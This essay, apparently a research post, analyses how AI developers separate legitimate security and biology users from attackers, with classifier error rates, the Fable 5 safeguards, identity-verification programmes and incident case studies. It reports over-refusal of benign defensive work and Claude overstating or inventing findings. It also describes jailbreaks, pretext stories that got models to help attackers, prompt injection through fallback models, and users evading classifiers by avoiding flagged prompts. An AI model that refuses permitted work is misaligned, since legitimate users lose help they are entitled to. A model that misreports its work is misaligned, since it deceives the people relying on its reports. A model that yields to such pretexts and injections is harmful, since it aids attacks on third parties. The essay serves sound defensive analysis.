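The system would still be useful, since it would stop nearly all the attackers, but those rates would limit what the developer could fairly conclude about the people behind the requests. Banning everyone whose request triggered a block would be absurd, though asking them for more information might be reasonable. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar point about hackers among a network's users: acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless.

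Developers can also move the line between what they allow and what they block. In July 2026, Anthropic described a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, a band of mostly harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening the margin raises both s and f because, as Axelsson illustrates, a broader definition of what to detect produces more correct detections and more false alarms.

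### When the engineer and the thief send the same words

Moving the line helps only if harmful and legitimate requests look different. Statisticians measure this difference with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the person is an attacker divided by the probability of seeing it if they are not. Multiplying the odds that someone is an attacker before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

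If the engineer and the thief are equally likely to send a particular request, word for word, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A text classifier must treat identical inputs alike, so it can't separate the two users. For these requests s equals f, and the formula above reduces to b, which means the blocked requests contain the same share of attackers as a random sample would. A larger classifier or more training data would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

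Many requests are less evenly balanced between legitimate and malicious uses than this. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request to search all of an organisation's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and then clear the logs. Legitimate users rarely need to do that, so the request is some evidence of bad intent. But the model would give an auditor with a good reason to send it the same answer it gives a thief.

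A user's explanation for a request is weak evidence of intent because an attacker can type whichever explanation works. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different preambles, and all three refused one and complied with the other. They therefore set stated intent aside and judge each request by its technical content: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful that attack could be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. Scanning private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more, and finding targets online and running the exploits against them completes most of the attack.

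This is a sensible way to decide what to offer everyone, but it sorts requests rather than people. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) argues that defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them, so they also cannot avoid suspicion by choosing gentler words.

Attackers can also break a plainly harmful request into ordinary ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. A model that refuses only the plainly harmful request would still answer the attacker's ordinary ones, but refusing those would also block the vaccine researcher.

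Anthropic accepted much of this in its July statement. It put penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit development and similar work in a "high-risk dual use" category, and said that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expected Fable 5 to block such work until the company had better controls to limit access to "known good actors". Fable therefore did not discriminate between users for those tasks, because it withheld the capability from both the engineer and the thief.

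### What outside evidence adds

A developer can do better with evidence that attackers find hard to copy, such as proof of identity or an employer's confirmation. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with exploits and 1,000 of them are attackers, a much higher share than before because attackers particularly want this help. If a check passes 90% of genuine users and 5% of attackers, it admits 8,100 genuine users and 50 attackers. Attackers fall from 10% of those asking to about 0.6% of those admitted.

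An attacker is one-eighteenth as likely as a genuine user to pass, so a pass lowers the odds that the user is an attacker from 1:9 to 1:162. Rereading the request could not change the odds if attackers and genuine users send identical ones.

But 50 attackers still get in, and the check shuts out 900 legitimate users. Its value depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer had been serving everyone, the check blocks 950 attackers but also those 900 legitimate users. If it had been refusing everyone, as with Fable 5, the check gives access to 8,100 legitimate users and 50 attackers. Wybitul uses the second comparison to argue that developers can start with requests they already refuse. Legitimate users then lose nothing, since they can accept the refusal or prove who they are, but safety suffers unless the check deters nearly all attackers.

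The 5% figure also holds only if each attacker tries once. An attacker who could try 20 times, with an independent 5% chance each time, would have about a 64% chance of getting in at least once. A check therefore has to recognise people who come back under another name. A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence, because a forged letter from an employer may defeat two checks that both depend on the employer's word.

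An identity check alone cannot reveal a user's purpose. Some of the 50 may be who they say they are, like the engineer who plans to rob a former employer.

### How much error is acceptable

No one can reasonably hold a developer to a standard of perfection that weapons law does not impose on armies. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that many critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction. *Amended Protocol II* to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons even sets permitted failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance. States must design these mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days and, with a backup mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. An army could therefore scatter 10,000 such mines and have ten still live four months later without breaking this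 rule.

A similar limit would be harder to apply to AI safeguards than to a mine's self-destruct mechanism, because attackers look for jailbreaks and share the ones that work. A detection rate measured before release may soon be too optimistic.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. A developer hires people to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long each request takes. If the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time they would need to get a new account. It then estimates how many novices would still try, and how many would succeed. The developer must keep expected harm below a threshold, and keep testing after release so that it can respond before the risk passes that threshold. This seems a better standard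 than a fixed error rate, because it accounts for attackers who give up and those who try again. But it depends heavily on expert estimates, and someone still has to choose the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

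The harm each error causes also matters. At the 5% false positive rate in the table, the system blocks about 505 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile only if stopping the average harmful request prevents more than 505 times the harm caused by blocking a legitimate one. At a 0.1% rate, it need only prevent about ten times as much. Annoying an engineer for a few minutes is justified if it prevents an attack on a hospital's emergency power, but not if it prevents a prank. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks cause most of the damage, which is a good reason to accept many false positives for a few capabilities and very few for the rest.

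The relevant harm is the model's uplift, which Clymer and colleagues calculate by estimating the risk with the safeguarded model available and subtracting the estimated risk if the developer doesn't release it. Uplift can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would add no uplift today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

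Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the baseline further. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that well-funded attackers whom a developer turns away will use these models instead, getting slightly worse results and paying for their own computers. If so, letting such an attacker through adds only the harm they could not have done with an open model. The same reasoning applies to the engineer, who can also use an open model, so false positives may do less harm than they seem to.

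Uplift is difficult to measure, though. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, warns that benchmarks may overstate how much models help untrained people. But its participants may not have got the most out of the models, which are now more than a year old.

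Using other companies' products as the baseline creates a further problem. Suppose five developers release equally capable models within a month. All but the first can truthfully say that attackers already had something just as good, so their own release added almost nothing. If each then weakens its safeguards for that reason, an attacker who would have faced five barriers faces none. A developer that wants to avoid this should compare its model with what attackers can already obtain, counting a rival's model only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards.

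## Inferring intent from requests and conduct

Even without asking for identification, developers have some evidence about their users from the messages people send, the model's answers, and each account's history. An engineer and a thief both produce this evidence by using the model, but the thief can word requests to look like the engineer's.

### The model's own judgment

The simplest safeguard is the model itself, which developers reward during training for refusing harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones. It learns to weigh a request's wording, the earlier conversation and any explanation the user gives. It can use details that a list of banned words would miss, such as a mention of the hospital's patching schedule.

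Training a model to refuse more malicious requests often makes it refuse more legitimate work. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cyber-related tests of Claude Code, its programming tool, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

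Better use of context could reduce both kinds of error. For *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan, Feng and colleagues (2025) paired questionable requests with safe and unsafe contexts and asked people to judge each pair. Context strongly affected people's judgments, but the models' responses often didn't match them, and commercial models did worst in contexts that people considered safe. Those models are now nearly two years old, but later work points to a similar problem.

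*Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend networks against professional attackers. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening systems against attack. Models refused more often when users said they were authorized to do the work.

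That suspicion may be justified. If attackers claim authority more often than defenders do, the claim is evidence of an attack. But the sample came from defenders, so it shows how the suspicion hinders them, not whether it would catch attackers. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. More careful reading would not settle which model is right, because neither the engineer nor the thief has provided any evidence that a model could check.

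### Limiting the answer instead of judging the user

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle such requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah, Brakman and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier ChatGPT models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. They could therefore give full help to a thief with a good story and refuse an engineer who phrased a request clumsily.

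Safe-completion training teaches a model to be as helpful as possible without producing content that breaks OpenAI's safety policy. Answers that break the policy lose reward, with larger losses for more serious breaches. Answers that stay within it earn reward for being useful. A refusal can also earn some reward if it includes a reason and a safe alternative.

Such a model, if asked about the flaw in the hospital's remote-access system, might explain how the flaw works, how to check which version a machine is running and how to install the fix, but it would leave out the working exploit. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way and found that it was more helpful than a model trained to refuse, and safer on dual-use requests. Its remaining failures were also less severe.

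This makes misjudging someone less harmful, since the thief gets less and the engineer gets more. But both still get the same answer, so the developer has to pick one level of detail for everyone, and an engineer who needs the exploit to find out which machines are vulnerable has to look elsewhere.

### How Claude Fable 5 sorts requests

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. These safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request.

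| Category | Examples | Intended treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
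| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating break-ins | Allow |

The categories sort tasks by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because attackers gain far more. A task's category can also change as other companies' products improve, so finding a certain type of flaw moves from the high-risk category to the low-risk one once rival models can find it.

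The classifiers work in two stages, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The first screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, for signs of misuse. The second examines whatever the first flagged and makes the final decision. This presumably saves computing power, since most traffic never reaches the second stage.

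When the classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. False positives therefore do less harm than outright refusals would, because the engineer loses the best available help but can usually keep working.

Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable. Besides catching more dangerous requests, the margin protects against minor jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only the harmless requests just inside it, not the dangerous ones further in.

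Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked nearly all biology questions at launch so that it could release the model for other work while it refined the classifier. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now ask about their lab results or study for an exam, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

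### What false positives cost

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is not a false positive rate. It also includes triggers for biology and for attempts to copy the model through mass querying, and it counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests. If attackers are rare, nearly all of these triggers affected legitimate users.

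An average also doesn't show which users are affected. If 3% of sessions involved security or biology work and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall figure would still be below 5%, but those users would lose access to Fable whenever they tried to use it for that work.

Measuring a false positive rate requires requests known to be harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* uses academic multiple-choice questions and counts how many the classifier blocks, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It describes any such rate as a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

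Another way to measure how much safeguards interfere with legitimate work is to compare Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that the benchmark's 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. But it says these safeguards were earlier and less precise than those it released, so the released version may interfere less than the gap suggests. The size of the gap is also uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points.

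Security researchers noticed the false positives almost immediately. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Matt Suiche, a veteran researcher, complained that asking for secure code led to a downgrade and said the system seemed "keyword based". Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable would not even read a blog post tangentially about security. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable sent his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8.

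Anthropic's list puts secure coding and incident response in the benign category. If the researchers described their requests accurately, these were errors even by the company's standards, though its wide margin made them likely. A few complaints are not enough to establish how common such errors were or to prove that the classifiers look for keywords. But an honest user would find it hard to distinguish a system that looks for keywords from one that reacts to the subject of a request.

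Anthropic replied that it had started out cautious so it could release the model sooner, and that it would reduce false positives over time. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on LessWrong, defends the choice by arguing that the practical alternative to Fable was Opus all the time, not unrestricted Mythos. This is a good answer to an engineer who would otherwise have had only Opus, but it is less persuasive to one who can buy a comparable model from a competitor. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

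The rate has since fallen. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the new cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the public use Fable to find vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write exploits for them. A developer can always reduce false positives by permitting what it used to block, so we also need to know how false negatives changed to tell whether the classifiers have become better at telling requests apart.

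Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again credits Fable's safeguards with making a public release possible. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic describes the new model's safeguards as no weaker than the previous model's. If so, the classifiers did improve. The two reductions cannot be multiplied together, because one counts false positives and the other counts all blocked requests.

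### How hard the classifiers are to beat

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. According to SC Media, they made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each working only for a particular, simpler task.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours of testing is weaker evidence than it may seem. If testers found them at random, at an average of one every 333 hours, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. A state intelligence service could easily spend more than 1,000 hours searching.

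The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress, and within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days it could also get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, though it did not complete a long attack. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the time it took did not measure Fable's relative robustness.

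In one of Anthropic's automated tests, an AI attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5, about a tenfold reduction, but the tasks were mostly simple.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their findings prompted a US government order that took the model offline in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier now blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but the figure does not cover any other technique.

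The blocked behaviour may not have been very dangerous either. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the prompts were meant to support defensive work. The new classifier closed a gap that gave attackers very little help but, as Anthropic acknowledged, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

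The fallback creates a different weakness, a vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads for its user. Paddo reports that in one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1, the safeguards sent 64% of the requests to weaker models, and that every successful attack came from those models' answers and none from Fable's own 2,826.

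This does not prove that Fable would have resisted the attacks that worked on the fallback models. The classifiers had already removed the most suspicious requests, so Fable probably faced the easier ones. But Anthropic similarly found that its own system, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks, measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

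### When the user has a good story

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) recounts that the operators posed as a legitimate security firm and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

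Some outside experts doubted this account, asking in Ars Technica's November 2025 coverage why attackers would get so much more out of the model than ordinary users do. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, that other defenders could check. Anthropic said that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. But these doubts mostly concern how much the model did on its own. The pretext is easier to believe because Google has described a similar one.

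*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes a person with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused. The person then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal competition in which people break into practice systems, and Gemini gave help that would also work against a real system. The person kept citing the contest in later requests.

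The story worked because real contestants ask for such help. Suppose 30% of genuine requests of this kind mention a contest, but only 3% of attackers' requests do. Mentioning a contest is then good evidence of innocence. Once attackers learn this and mention contests as often as genuine users do, the developer can no longer use the mention to tell them apart. A refusal can speed up this learning, because the attacker can try a different explanation a minute later.

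Malicious users can hide their intent even more easily in biology, because legitimate research can look alarming. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research of this kind.

A user can mislead an AI about their intent while telling the truth about their background. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have also collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the victims. If Claude had asked whether this person had experience of authorised security testing, they might have truthfully said yes.

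Attackers can also do without a cover story by splitting a project into parts that look innocent, as GTG-1002 did. A developer can then see the harm only by connecting the requests. This is difficult when the attacker spreads them across several accounts, and impossible for one company when some of them go to a competitor's model.

### What an account's history adds

Developers therefore monitor what accounts do over time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

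The number of techniques someone used, an obvious warning sign, correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it connected Claude to hacking tools in a way that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

The best single indicator was lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Only 54 of the 832 users sought help with this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most users instead wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them used Claude to develop malware.

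The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may be using AI for more dangerous work, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not representative even of the attackers Anthropic caught.

A more serious limit for user discrimination is that the study contains no legitimate users, so it can show how dangerous attackers differ from less dangerous ones but not how attackers differ from authorised testers. A penetration tester hired by a hospital will also try to move between its machines. Before treating this lateral movement as evidence of crime, Anthropic would need to know how often authorised testers ask for help with it. Similarly, 80% of the banned users worked in Claude Code, but so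 do many ordinary programmers.

Monitoring also requires records, which many businesses do not want a supplier to keep. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable models when it launched Fable 5, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. It deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, so if someone spreads a project over three months, investigators may never see all of it at once.

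Anthropic relaxed the rule in September after customers objected. Eligible businesses can now use Fable with no retention until a new system is ready. They will then store the records on infrastructure they control. Automated checks will continue, but by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. Unlike a hospital whose employee misused the model, a criminal company with an enterprise account would have no reason to investigate.

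### The delay between harm and ban

An account's history reveals more as the account does more, so this evidence often arrives late. After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. By then the group had already broken into some of its targets.

Criminals can work much faster than that. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They breached one software company and stole its data in bulk within hours. In another case, they went from one stolen developer token, a credential for software access, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

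A ban can't undo such a theft, though it may prevent the next one. Real-time classifiers can act before the harm occurs, but often with evidence from only a single conversation. Investigators have much more evidence, and they can use their findings to retrain the classifiers, which helps against later attackers who behave similarly.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in these cases, except in one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is only modest evidence that the safeguards are strong. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, but the public had Fable for only about two of those months. The report also describes only a selection of the cases Anthropic detected. Some attackers may have preferred older Claude models because they had fewer restrictions.

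A customer's good record can also protect someone who steals that customer's API key, as one of the ShinyHunters cases shows. The attackers stole a key from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and continued to attack a nonprofit. Anthropic's records of that key would have begun with the legitimate customer's work, and the thieves' requests would have looked like more of that customer's activity.

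## Verifying who the user is

Requests and account histories can mislead, so developers have begun asking some customers to prove who they are through know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those used by banks. The proof comes from a passport office, a company register or an employer, so an attacker can't improve it by rewording a request.

### The chain of evidence

Before a developer can give the hospital's security engineer a working exploit because of who they are, it has to establish five facts.

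| Fact | Typical evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The identity document is genuine | Its security features | A good forgery |
| The applicant is its holder | A live selfie that matches the photo | A lookalike or a faked video |
| The holder belongs to the organisation | A company email address or the employer's word | A former employee whose address still works |
| The organisation does the work it claims | Accreditation, past reports, a public register | A shell company with a convincing website |
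| The person at the keyboard is the one who passed | A security key or a registered device | A stolen or borrowed login |

Someone who steals the engineer's login after the earlier checks are complete has to get past only the last one, and is then trusted because the passport and the hospital are genuine. In the GTG-1002 spying campaign, by contrast, the operators simply told Claude that they worked for a security firm. Requiring company records would have made this pretext harder to use but not impossible, because a state intelligence service can set up a firm.

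An engineer who plans to rob a former employer passes all five checks without lying. Permission from the target's owner is the closest thing to evidence of purpose. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) makes wider access depend on stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. With a letter from the hospital, a developer could compare the systems listed in it with the ones the model is attacking, but still wouldn't know whether the tester plans to sell what the test finds.

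### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI launched its programme for security work in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered people acting in good faith. By April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) was describing a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Individuals prove their identity on OpenAI's website and companies apply through their OpenAI representative, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*.

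Since 1 June, individuals have also had to turn on phishing-resistant account security to use OpenAI's most permissive cyber models. A fake login page can trick someone into typing a password and a six-digit code, which the attacker then enters on the real site within seconds. A hardware key or passkey prevents this because it works only with the real site. Organisations can instead attest that their own single sign-on system has this protection.

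Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide updated in October 2026, requires individuals to provide a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. They must have the physical document in hand, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital driving licences and employee badges. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. These checks don't necessarily establish nationality, which a driving licence often doesn't show. Anthropic could not check nationality in June 2026, when export controls made it important.

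Teams that carry out authorised attacks to test systems have to prove much more about their work. The hospital's own testing team would need evidence of a security programme, such as a current certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It would name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also need certified testers, public research or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm could instead show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

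Anthropic also wants these teams to have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, but it relies largely on organisations' own attestations that they do. It can enforce its rules on API keys more directly. Its basic tier for defenders accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept no API keys at all. A seven-day limit would have helped in the ShinyHunters case in which thieves used one stolen key for about three weeks, but it would have done little to stop the thieves who took over a victim's cloud systems in three hours.

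Biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and the proposed use. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. If a laboratory has its own safety officers, the developer can hold someone besides the applicant responsible.

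Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company has been working with the US government on access for life scientists. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program was invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites researchers to apply but doesn't list the evidence they need.

### Customers the developer never meets

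Many people reach a model through another company, which may know them much better than the developer does. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that OpenAI may limit its permissive models on third-party platforms, where it can have less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

Anthropic has tried to extend its checks to the cloud platforms that sell Claude. A customer links a cloud account by running a command that shows they administer it. Access through Amazon Bedrock is still very limited, because Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default and Bedrock does not yet support it.

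Anthropic treats resale more strictly, and a security firm needs separate approval for every service it offers to clients. Its staff may use Claude and deliver finished work that they have reviewed, but clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. With such a product, Anthropic would have checked the seller but not the customers writing the requests. Even under the permitted arrangement, a thief could pose as the hospital's IT manager and hire the firm to test the hospital, and only the firm would be in a position to notice.

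Contracts for zero data retention weaken the last step of verification. Even if the developer checked the customer thoroughly at the start, it has no earlier conversations to examine if it later suspects that the account has changed hands. Under an earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic turned away customers with these contracts. It now requires retention by default but lets organisations with an existing exemption join for internal work. The gap should narrow once Anthropic's new system for customer-held records is ready, which Kovacs describes in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026).

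### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it shared the model with a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations to give defenders a head start. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

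The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search unsecured websites. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length, explains how they gained access: one member had permission to use models and software for a job at a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at the AI training startup Mercor had exposed that format.

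The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members had been using Mythos regularly, according to Bloomberg's source, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. To keep Anthropic from noticing them, they avoided cybersecurity prompts and built things like simple websites, so a classifier looking for dangerous requests would have had nothing to flag.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The contractor episode in Anthropic's August risk report is probably the same incident, since The Next Web reports that an outside tip revealed the episode in April and that it involved Mythos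 Preview, among other models. But the accounts differ on the method. Bloomberg's source described a guessed location and existing permissions, while Anthropic described contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key.

Better passport checks would probably not have helped, because the contractor was, as far as anyone has reported, a real person with a real job. The failure was in deciding which models that job required and then letting other forum members use the same access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor that held credentials. If each model had required a separate permission, correctly guessing the model's location would not have been enough to gain access.

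The number of people with access also made a leak likely. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, says that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance that nobody does is only about 5%. With 75 people, the most that Anthropic now allows an approved testing team, it is about 93%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a shortcut that depended on an insider is weak evidence for that.

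### Anonymous accounts in bulk

Attackers can also avoid identification without an insider. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes state-backed and criminal groups seeking anonymous access to premium AI services. Some use software that automates registration, including the text-message check, and quickly switches to new accounts. Others send their requests through middleware that combines many accounts, possibly with several developers, behind a single connection. Banning one account then removes only a small part of the supply, and each developer may see only a fragment of what any one person is doing.

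These findings concern ordinary paid accounts, and do not show that the same tools can get past a check that requires a photo ID and a live selfie. Faking a face and a document is harder to automate than receiving a text message. But a real person could pass the check and then rent out the account. Google suggests that developers analyse network data associated with the middleware, which could reveal account sharing that an identity check would miss.

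### What banks have found

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme to three parts of a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) work: identifying each customer, learning their normal activity, and watching high-risk customers more closely.

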